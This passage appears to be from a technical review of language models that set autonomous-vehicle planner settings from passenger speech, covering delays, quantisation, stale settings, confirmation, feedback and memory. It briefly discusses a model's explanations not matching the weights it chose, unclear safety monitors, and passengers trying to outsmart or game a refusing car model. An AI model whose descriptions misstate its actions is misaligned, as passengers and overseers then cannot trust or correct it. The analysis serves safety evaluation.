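The specification suggests five measures: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, specifying values, reward modelling and robustness testing. A carmaker that buys access to a closed model can test it and write instructions for it, but usually can't retrain it or inspect its training data. Feakins and colleagues equate specifying values for a language model with putting instructions in its prompt. They regard this as unproven in safety-critical uses until someone tests it in context. They cite a comparison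 with a fox guarding the henhouse, because the model that might misbehave is also the one that has to follow the instructions.

Their argument requires evidence at three stages: choosing the model, evaluating it, and adding guardrails. They found the evidence for choosing a model relatively untested. The evaluation stage was incomplete because all the models made errors, so a manufacturer would have to fine-tune its model thoroughly for the car. The guardrail stage was also incomplete, since it was unclear how a safety monitor would work.

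The argument about slow answers uses ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. It requires adequate computing hardware, a suitable model, and continued testing and monitoring. It was also incomplete, because most of the models responded too slowly for safe steering. Misreadings fit the standard's description too, since the microphone, the model and the car can all work as designed and still produce the wrong lane change.

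Delayed steering doesn't cover every hazard the experiment found. A refusal to stop or a slow reply can delay an action, but the left lane change would have been a prompt response in the wrong direction. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only some of the risks. The argument would need a different top-level hazard for a planner like Delft's, which keeps steering when the model gives no output. The manufacturer would have to show that no settings the model can choose, for whatever reason, leave other road users with too little room.

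## What happens while the car waits for the model?

The car keeps driving with the planner's current settings while the language model generates a reply, and the planner adopts the new settings when they arrive. The planner that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues built at Delft recomputes every 100 milliseconds, so during a 2.5-second wait it makes 25 plans with the old weights, each based on updated positions of the surrounding traffic.

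In LanguageMPC, the model makes a decision every few seconds and the controller handles everything in between, an arrangement Sha and colleagues call a dual-frequency system. If the connection to a remote model drops in a tunnel, a car built this way keeps its last settings and can still brake for a queue of traffic.

The wait is a harder problem for some end-to-end systems. According to *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), LMDrive runs its model on every second time step and repeats the previous control command in between. A repeated steering command can be wrong as soon as the road bends, whereas a planner with old weights still computes a new steering angle.

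The two-speed arrangement still leaves the settings out of date. If each reply takes 2.5 seconds and the model starts a new one as soon as it finishes the last, the settings are based on a scene that is 2.5 seconds old when they arrive and 5 seconds old when the next ones replace them. In LanguageMPC's left-turn example, the two cars would have met before the first reply arrived.

Sha and colleagues argue that high-level driving decisions usually change slowly, and that the model only influences soft costs, so the controller can still react. This argument is reasonable for a car following a lorry on a motorway. It is less reassuring at a junction, because LanguageMPC treats safe distance as a soft cost too. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be too slow for events that unfold in under a second.

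### How long the models take

The last column shows how far a car travels at 100 km/h during the delay.

| System and model | What the delay covers | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageMPC, GPT-3.5 | One decision | About 2.5 s | 69 m |
| LanguageMPC, emergency shortcut | One shortened decision | Under 1.5 s | Under 42 m |
| Talk2Drive, GPT-4 on a remote server | Model only | 1.4–1.8 s | 39–50 m |
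| York test, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Speech to action | 1.83 s (worst 4.62 s) | 51 m (128 m) |
| York test, GPT-5.2 | Speech to action | 3.09 s (worst 4.55 s) | 86 m (126 m) |
| York test, Claude Opus 4.5 | Speech to action | 3.65 s (worst 5.24 s) | 101 m (145 m) |
| York test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Speech to action | Worst 105 s | 2.9 km |
| Purdue test car, GPT-4o | Model only | 4.84–5.82 s | 134–162 m |
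| Purdue test car, on-board Qwen-VL | Model only | 1.64–1.98 s | 46–55 m |

In the York test, Feakins and colleagues included speech recognition in the measured time, and it took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, speech recognition was at least 65% of the total, so a faster language model would have made little difference. Talk2Drive's passengers also had to wait for speech recognition, which is not included in the time in the table.

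Gemini's model stage alone averaged 17.5 seconds, or about 14.6 seconds without one reply that took 103. Feakins and colleagues attribute the delay to Gemini's reasoning before it answers, and conclude that models of this kind are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their conclusion makes sense for delayed steering, the hazard they studied. But if the planner keeps driving during the delay, a 15-second wait for a gentler ride would annoy a carsick passenger without putting them in danger.

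Adding worked examples to the prompt can improve a model's answers without the delay that reasoning adds. *PlannerForge* (2026) tested language models on a different task, preparing traffic scenarios for testing planners. Step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3.6-plus's failure rate from 1% to zero but raised the delay from 2.2 to 3.6 seconds. Using worked examples instead also cut failures to zero, and the delay stayed at 2.2 seconds. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and a locally run gpt-oss:20b, took about one second with no failures. Similar delays seem achievable for planner settings, although passengers' requests are vaguer than this task.

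### "Smoother, please" and "stop here"

A three-second wait hardly matters to a passenger who says "I'm late," or to one who asks for a smoother ride and has probably been uncomfortable for minutes already.

If a passenger says "Stop here" at 30 km/h, the car travels 26 metres during GPT-5.2's average delay, then another 17 metres while braking gently at 2 m/s². A passenger who wanted to get out at a shop would have to walk back a short distance. If the passenger had seen a cyclist that the sensors missed, the delay could turn a near miss into a collision.

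A request can therefore be urgent even if it doesn't name a manoeuvre. "Slow down, there's ice" concerns driving style, but a car doing 100 km/h covers 86 metres before GPT-5.2's answer takes effect. In the same time, it may become too late to carry out a request to overtake a lorry because the gap in the next lane has closed.

For urgent requests, the slowest replies matter more than the average. GPT-3.5 Turbo was faster than GPT-5.2 on average, but its slowest reply was slightly slower. Thirty commands per model are too few to establish a worst case. If one reply in a hundred took a minute, thirty commands would include no such reply about 74% of the time.

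### Running the model inside the car

An on-board model doesn't need an internet connection, but it has to fit on a smaller computer. Engineers usually compress it by quantisation, which stores each of the model's internal numbers with fewer bits.

Cui and colleagues compressed their Qwen-VL model to four bits per number for the Purdue car. Their method identifies the 1% of numbers that matter most and rescales them so that rounding does less damage. Without compression the model would hardly have been usable, because its nine billion numbers take up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the car's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A4000, has 16 gigabytes of memory. At four bits each, they take up about 4.5 gigabytes.

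The compressed model answered in roughly a third of GPT-4o's time. The paper's conclusion gives an average of 1.6 seconds, but the times for the three manoeuvres in its results average 1.8 seconds.

The paper doesn't compare the compressed model with its uncompressed version, so it is unclear how much compression reduced the model's quality. The on-board model adapted less well to bad weather than GPT-4o, scoring 71.9 against 88.6 for lane changes and 67.8 against 85.0 for left turns. But GPT-4o is much larger and was trained differently, so compression may explain little of the gap.

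Baumann and colleagues did make that comparison for their race car. They timed the models on the car's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX (a compact board for robots), and on an RTX 3090 (a desktop graphics card).

| Model | Jetson, uncompressed | Jetson, compressed | RTX 3090, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 30.5 s | 5.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 15.3 s | 4.8 s | 0.75 s |

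Compression barely affected how well the models judged the driving. Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 87.0%, and Phi-3-mini's rose from 82.6% to 85.0%, probably by chance. The effect on planner settings was larger for Qwen, which lost about a tenth of its improvement over the default settings.

The paper's headline figure is a 10.5-fold increase in tokens per second. Qwen's delay fell only 5.5-fold because the compressed model wrote 121 tokens, while the uncompressed one wrote 64. At the faster rate, a 64-token answer would have taken 2.9 seconds. Keeping explanations short, or writing them after the settings, may therefore save as much time as buying a better computer.

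The compressed models also ran on llama.cpp, software designed for fast replies, so compression alone doesn't explain the speedup. The supposedly uncompressed model on the Jetson may already have been partly compressed. At 16 bits, Qwen's seven billion parameters should need 14 gigabytes of memory, but the paper lists 6.9.

Even 5.5 seconds is slow for a system that checks its own driving. The race car needs one reply to judge the driving and another to change the settings. If each takes 5.5 seconds, the correction arrives 11 seconds after the driving that prompted it. At its usual speed of 5 to 7 m/s, the car travels at least 55 metres in that time.

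Small models also tend to understand less. When Liu and colleagues tested planner-switching scripts, only the largest models identified more than 85% of passengers' intentions. In a later paper from the same group, *From Language to Driving* (2026), Liu, Gong and colleagues try to make a small model good enough. The model plans a long task one segment at a time, writing in a restricted language made for scheduling planners. A fast inner loop carries out the schedule and controls the car. The researchers train the model further by trial and error in simulated traffic, and they report that the system completes more instructions than several alternatives while remaining safe. Planning in segments should also help with delay, since the model can base each segment on a more recent scene.

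The delay can be much shorter when the model has less to do. *GridDriver* (2026) describes an on-board model that produces a driving plan in 33 milliseconds and a sentence explaining the plan in 153 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, another desktop card. The 153 milliseconds don't include interpreting a passenger's request.

### When an old scene matters

A delay does not always make the settings worse. *AutoMoT* (2026) tested an end-to-end driving model in which the slower part, which interprets the scene, used images one second older than those the path planner had. The error in the predicted path three seconds ahead grew by only 1.3%. But this is an average over many scenes, and most seconds of driving resemble the one before, so it could hide larger errors in a few cases where the scene changed completely.

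The Delft ramp crash shows what such a case could look like, since the settings were meant for a car that had already merged. A late switch to cautious settings before a merge is more dangerous than a late switch to faster settings afterwards, which only makes the car take longer to pick up speed. At 100 km/h, a car would travel 69 metres with its motorway settings during a 2.5-second reply, and the Delft system also waits for the passenger's approval. Software could avoid this by using the map to request cautious settings well before the ramp.

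A setting could also have an expiry time. None of the systems described here puts one on weights or speeds, although lane-change requests do expire in the Nagoya planner and the Purdue simulation with the Jev model.

Different settings would need different expiry times. A vehicle that LanguageMPC marks as irrelevant may become relevant within a second, but a carsick passenger may want gentle driving for the whole trip. The software would also need safe settings to return to when one expires, and it shouldn't switch back to them halfway through a merge.

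### Checking that the scene still matches

A more direct remedy is to compare the scene the model received with the scene when its answer arrives. For a planner with adjustable weights, the software could store a few important facts, such as the lane, the speed limit and whether the car has merged. If any of these has changed, it would discard the answer and ask again. On the Delft ramp, checking whether the car had left the ramp would have been enough to reject the dangerous settings.

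The list of facts has to be short. If it included every nearby vehicle's position, the scene would change before almost every reply, and a passenger in heavy traffic might never get new settings.

No planner-settings system described here makes this comparison for weights, but Liu and colleagues' scripts do something close to it. Their triggers keep an old script from starting a lane change until there is a gap. When the researchers delayed the model, the car gradually completed fewer instructions, but the safety measures remained stable. This is the best evidence here that a system can tolerate slow replies, but it comes from a model that writes one script per request and may not apply to one that keeps rewriting the weights.

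End-to-end systems use related methods. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* keeps the model's stored understanding of the scene and rebuilds it only after certain events make it invalid. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) skips the model and continues with current observations as long as the previous plan is valid. In simulation, it skipped the model on about 71% of time steps.

### Changing the weights gradually

When new settings arrive, the planner could phase them in. If the model raises the reference speed from 15 to 20 m/s, the next speed in the toy planner with equal weights jumps from 12.5 to 15 m/s. If the software instead spreads the change over 20 planning cycles, the reference speed rises by 0.25 m/s per cycle, and the first next speed is only 12.6 m/s. A planner that runs ten times a second would complete the change in two seconds, and the software could cancel it during that time if the scene changed.

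None of the systems described here is reported to phase in new settings gradually. During a gradual change, the car briefly drives with untested blends of settings, which weakens the case for using a small set of tested presets. Phasing in every change would also delay those that make the car more cautious. It would make sense to phase in a higher speed but apply a longer headway or a lower speed target immediately, leaving the planner's acceleration limits to prevent a jolt.

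### A faster route for urgent words

LanguageMPC has a shortcut for emergencies, which a rule detects from the traffic rather than from the passenger's words. In an emergency, the model skips selecting the relevant vehicles and goes straight to choosing the action and weights. The paper doesn't explain whether the controller then keeps the model's last selection or considers every vehicle. Only considering every vehicle would help if the emergency involved one that the model had ruled out.

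None of the systems described here has a shortcut that lets words like "stop" bypass the language model. A shortcut that relied on Whisper's transcript would still leave a delay of more than a second. A small model that detects only those words could respond sooner, and a physical button would avoid speech recognition altogether.

The detector would sometimes misfire, since "stop" also occurs in "Don't stop here" and "My stop is the next one". The car could therefore begin to slow gently when the detector picks up the word, while the language model confirms or cancels the stop. At 50 km/h, slowing by 1 m/s² for three seconds reduces the speed to 39 km/h. A false alarm would delay the passenger by a few seconds, and after a real request the car would already have slowed when the full answer arrived. The planner would still have to check the traffic behind and find a safe place to stop.

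## Can confirmation, feedback and memory catch a misreading?

A bounds check accepts a legal speed even if the passenger wanted a different one. The passenger can catch this mistake, so some systems ask for approval before they change any settings. Others adjust the settings after a complaint, or store complaints for later trips. These methods work best for mistakes that a passenger can recognise in a description or feel in the ride.

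### Asking before the settings change

The Delft planner adopts new weights only after the passenger agrees, but the passenger never sees the weights. The software presents the plain-language description from the end of the model's answer, and the passenger says whether it matches the behaviour they intended. If the passenger objects, the software adds the objection to the conversation, and the model produces new ratings and a new description. This repeats until the passenger agrees.

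Martinez-Baselga and colleagues published four of these exchanges. In one, the passenger is "super late" and wants the car to be "super fast". In the model's first description, the car speeds up quickly, turns more sharply and has a higher target speed, while still avoiding collisions. The passenger replies that the car should keep it safe because there is a lot of traffic. In the second description, the car drives faster than before but puts safety first, takes more care with speed and steering, and stays centred in its lane. Its target speed is "slightly increased".

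These are the settings behind the two descriptions, with the weights calculated from the model's ratings:

| Setting | Engineers' value | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference speed (m/s) | – | 15 | 12 |
| Speed weight | 2.2 | 3.30 | 2.06 |
| Acceleration and braking weight | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Steering rate weight | 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Steering angle weight | 2.0 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
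| Path weight | 300 | 321 | 338 |
| Collision weight | 100 | 107 | 131 |

The passenger's objection sensibly raised the collision weight and reduced the incentive to speed up. It also lowered the reference speed from 15 to 12 m/s, but the description mentioned an increase. Both can be right if the car was doing 10 m/s before the conversation began, because it never adopted the 15 m/s setting. A passenger who has just asked for more caution could easily misunderstand the description and reject a change they would have liked.

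"More care with steering" is ambiguous in the same way. The steering weights are higher than in the first proposal but still 6% below the engineers' values, and the weight on acceleration and braking is 25% below. If the car had been using the engineers' values, the passenger would have agreed to more care and received settings that penalise sharp braking less. Ordinary code could remove the ambiguity about speed by displaying "Target speed: 43 km/h, currently 36", but this is harder to do for a steering weight.

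### What the passenger doesn't approve

The passenger approves a description, but the planner uses the weights, and the software doesn't check that they match. The dizzy passenger's description mentioned gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking, but not the 14% drop in the collision weight. The model had no practical way to mention the drop, because the software calculates the weights after the model has finished writing.

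Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's explanation may not match what it did, and that their work doesn't solve this problem. They respond that passengers can correct the car at any time during the drive. The model still has access to the whole conversation, so a passenger can ask it to keep the smoother steering but make the car more responsive.

Passenger feedback works well for correcting a jerky ride, which a passenger will notice quickly. It works much less well for a collision weight that is too low, which the passenger may not feel at all, or for a wrong target speed in heavy traffic, which they would probably notice only once the road cleared.

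No passengers took part in these tests. The researchers wrote the four replies in advance, and none corrects a misreading. For example, the dizzy passenger objects because they now feel better, and the one who asked for conservative driving adds that it shouldn't be too slow. The first description matched the first request every time. The tests therefore show that the model can revise a proposal, but not how often a passenger would notice a wrong one.

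A passenger can also approve something unsafe. In the fourth exchange, the passenger rejects a description of faster driving by repeating that they are very late. This objection made the proposal more aggressive, with a reference speed of 20 m/s, matching the highest in the tests. Confirmation might not have prevented the crash on the Delft ramp either. A passenger who wrongly believed the car had already merged would have had no reason to reject a description of speeding up to match the traffic.

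### Reporting what the car did

The passenger can also check a change after the car has made it. *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction* (Seegert, Moller and Betz, 2026) describes a system from the Technical University of Munich that calls a language model twice. In the first call, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turns a spoken request into a structured command, such as one that sets the maximum speed to 90 km/h. Ordinary software checks the command and passes it to Autoware. After Autoware reports success or failure, the second call generates a message for the passenger, including the reason for any rejection.

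The passenger therefore isn't told that the car will change lanes when the planner has refused. But a success only means that the car carried out the command, which may have been the wrong one. The model translated 194 of 200 test instructions correctly, and one of its six errors confused sideways acceleration with forward acceleration. Autoware could carry out the resulting command without any sign of a problem.

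A message that named the changed setting would help an attentive passenger spot a misreading. But the second call receives the passenger's original intent along with the result, so the model might just repeat the request. The 97% accuracy is for translating requests, not for the messages.

### Adjusting the settings after a comment

A comment such as "too close" is easier to use than a request for a "safe distance", because it compares the current behaviour with what the person wants. *ChatMPC* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii, 2023) used such comments to adjust a simulated cleaning robot that has to avoid vases and toys.

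Their rule changes a safety constraint instead of a cost weight. Let h be the squared distance from the robot to an obstacle, minus the square of a safety margin. It is positive outside the margin and zero at its edge. The constraint is

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

so γ is the largest share of h that the robot may use up in one step of 0.2 seconds. Vases and toys each have their own γ, which starts at 0.4. Each comment then changes it as follows:

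new γ = old γ × 2^s

Here s is −1 for more distance, +1 for less, and 0 for no change. "Separate from the vase" halves the vase's γ to 0.2, so the robot has to approach vases more gradually. "You don't have to be so careful about the toy" doubles the toy's γ to 0.8.

To choose s, the software uses Sentence-BERT, a model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers but doesn't write text. A classifier trained on 20 example sentences then assigns the result to one of four classes. In both simulated layouts, the robot's path moved away from the vases and towards the toys over three runs. But the two test comments were almost copies of training examples, so the experiment is better evidence for the update rule than for how well the robot interprets everyday speech.

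The rule handles changes of the wrong size well, because someone who finds the first change too small can repeat the comment and halve γ again. Changes in the wrong direction take longer to fix. If the software misreads a complaint about the vase, γ rises to 0.8, and the user needs two correctly interpreted complaints to reach the 0.2 they wanted. If it misreads the same sentence every time, each complaint raises γ further.

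The safety argument also has a flaw. Miyaoka and colleagues state that the constraint keeps the robot outside the margin for any positive γ, but in discrete time this is guaranteed only up to γ = 1. A second comment about being less careful with the toy would raise γ to 1.6. The right-hand side of the constraint would then be negative, so the robot could enter the margin.

The published rule has no upper limit, and the experiment ended one comment before this could happen. Capping γ at 1 would fix it.

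### Checking whether the planner can do it

Sometimes the planner has no suitable setting for a request. *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that checks for this. Some of the same researchers later developed the Delft car system. GPT-4o-mini reads the code of the robot's current cost function and judges whether that function can satisfy the request. If it can, a second call rates the cost terms, and the software divides each rating by the mean, as in the Delft car. If it can't, the model writes a new cost function.

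The researchers tried five requests with three cost functions, ten times each. The model made only two mistakes, and both times it chose to write an unnecessary new cost function. Such a mistake adds a few seconds, since changing the weights takes about 3 seconds in total and writing a new cost function takes about 7.

This check would be useful in the Delft car. If a passenger asked for a longer gap, the software could reply that it has no headway setting, which would be safer than letting the model write new code for a car in traffic. One of the ten new cost functions written for the robot was supposed to maximise the distance to the nearest person but minimised it instead. The robot's collision constraints stay in place whatever the model writes, so the robot would probably crowd people without hitting them.

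The weight ratings succeeded in all ten attempts for five of six test requests, but in only eight for "Be smoother." In the two failures, the model raised the ratings for smoothness but raised those for following the path more. Each weight is its rating divided by the mean rating, so if all five ratings start at 5, every weight is 1. If the two smoothness ratings then rise to 7 and the two path ratings to 9, the mean becomes 7.4 and the smoothness weights fall to 0.95. A description based on the ratings would still mention a smoother ride. The researchers suggest repeating the request or being more specific, but this only helps if the user notices the failure.

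They also ran ten simulations for each of six instructions in a corridor with pedestrians. Here are four of the results:

| Added instruction | Average speed (m/s) | Closest distance to a pedestrian (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 0.22 |
| "Drive quickly" | 2.56 | 0.19 |
| "Drive carefully" | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The robot told to be careful was much slower than the one told to drive quickly, but it passed closer to people. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that the results match the intention of the instructions, which is true for speed. But someone who asks a robot to be careful around pedestrians probably wants it to leave more space too. They might well approve a description of slower, smoother movement and discover the problem only when the robot passes very close to someone.

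Asking for a distance worked better, although the robot still came closer than 1.5 metres because the model could only express the request as a soft cost. None of the 60 runs ended in a collision. The researchers also gave a real robot changing instructions as it moved among four people. They left tests with non-expert users for later.

### Remembering what each person meant

Memory can help with phrases like "a bit faster", which may mean 5 km/h to one person and 15 to another. In Talk2Drive, the driver says "evaluate" and then comments on the ride. The software stores the original command, the model's program and the comment in that person's profile, and adds this history to later prompts. In one example, a person on the way to urgent care found the car "a little bit too fast", so the model should choose a slightly lower speed the next time they are in a hurry.

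Cui and colleagues tested this with three drivers in a car park, where the only changes were to speed. These are the takeover rates:

| Driver | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The paper reports that memory reduced the takeover rate by up to 65.2%, but it doesn't give the number of drives. If each driver made about 14 drives in each condition, driver A would have taken over twice without memory and once with it. The rate fell for all three drivers, which would happen about one time in eight if memory made no difference.

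The group's later on-board system keeps a searchable database for each person instead of adding the whole history to the prompt. When a passenger speaks, the software finds the most similar past instructions and gives the model the settings, scene description and passenger feedback for each. The test again had three participants, who took over in 44.44% of drives with the default settings, 24.44% with the model but no memory, and 6.67% with the model and memory.

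Those percentages fit 45 drives per condition, with 20, 11 and 3 takeovers. If memory made no difference and the drives were independent, a split at least as favourable to memory as 11 against 3 would occur about one time in 35. This is stronger evidence than the car park test, and suggests that memory helped nearly as much as the model's interpretation of the instructions. The size of the benefit is less certain, because these three people may have been harder to please than the seven in the main study. They took over about twice as often with the default settings.

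### How memory can preserve a mistake

Memory can't prevent the first misreading, because the passenger comments only after experiencing it. Memory can also store a misreading as a success. Suppose a passenger says "I'm running a little late" and the model sets a target of 70 km/h, but traffic holds the car at 40. The passenger arrives on time and says the ride was fine. On the next trip the road is clear, and the model has a record that pairs a target of 70 with this passenger's approval.

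Preferences can also carry over into the wrong conditions. Talk2Drive's stored records don't include the weather or traffic. The on-board system stores a description of the scene, but Cui and colleagues match past cases only on the wording of the instruction. If a passenger says "I'm late" on a snowy road, the system can therefore retrieve settings that the passenger liked on a dry one. The model could account for the difference, but it barely adapted its acceleration settings to bad weather. Searching by both instruction and scene would reduce the risk.

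Talk2Drive gives priority to the most recent response when a passenger has reacted differently to similar commands. This helps when the passenger's preferences change, but it lets one unusual trip outweigh many ordinary ones. For example, a passenger who felt sick on Monday might get a slower ride on Tuesday without knowing why.

Feng recommends comparing long-term memory with memory of only recent trips and with no memory, including after passengers correct a stored preference. The Purdue studies compared long-term memory with no memory. Comparing it with memory of only recent trips would show whether older records help or mainly preserve old mistakes.

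### When the car understands but refuses

Better understanding doesn't remove every conflict, because a driver can understand a passenger's complaint and still disagree with it. Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*, surveyed 50 people about disagreements between human drivers and their passengers. Most of these disagreements came from different judgments of risk, which led to complaints about speed, following distance, braking or overtaking.

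The researchers then put 14 people in a virtual-reality car that wouldn't break the speed limit. Participants had to collect a birthday cake under time pressure, which gave them a reason to argue. One group received fixed warnings, while the other could negotiate with GPT-4 Turbo, which used strategies such as distraction and appeals to social norms. The study reports that participants preferred the adaptive conversation but often tried to outsmart the model.

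Seegert and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that adaptive conversation increases trust and acceptance. With about seven people in each group, the result is only a rough indication. The car had also interpreted the request correctly and was refusing it, so the experiment didn't test whether conversation helps correct misreadings. More trust could even make misreadings harder to catch, if passengers questioned the model's descriptions less.

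Passengers who try to get around a refusal could also use the correction tools to do so. They could keep rejecting the Delft model's proposals until one included a higher speed, or tell Talk2Drive after every trip that the car was too slow.
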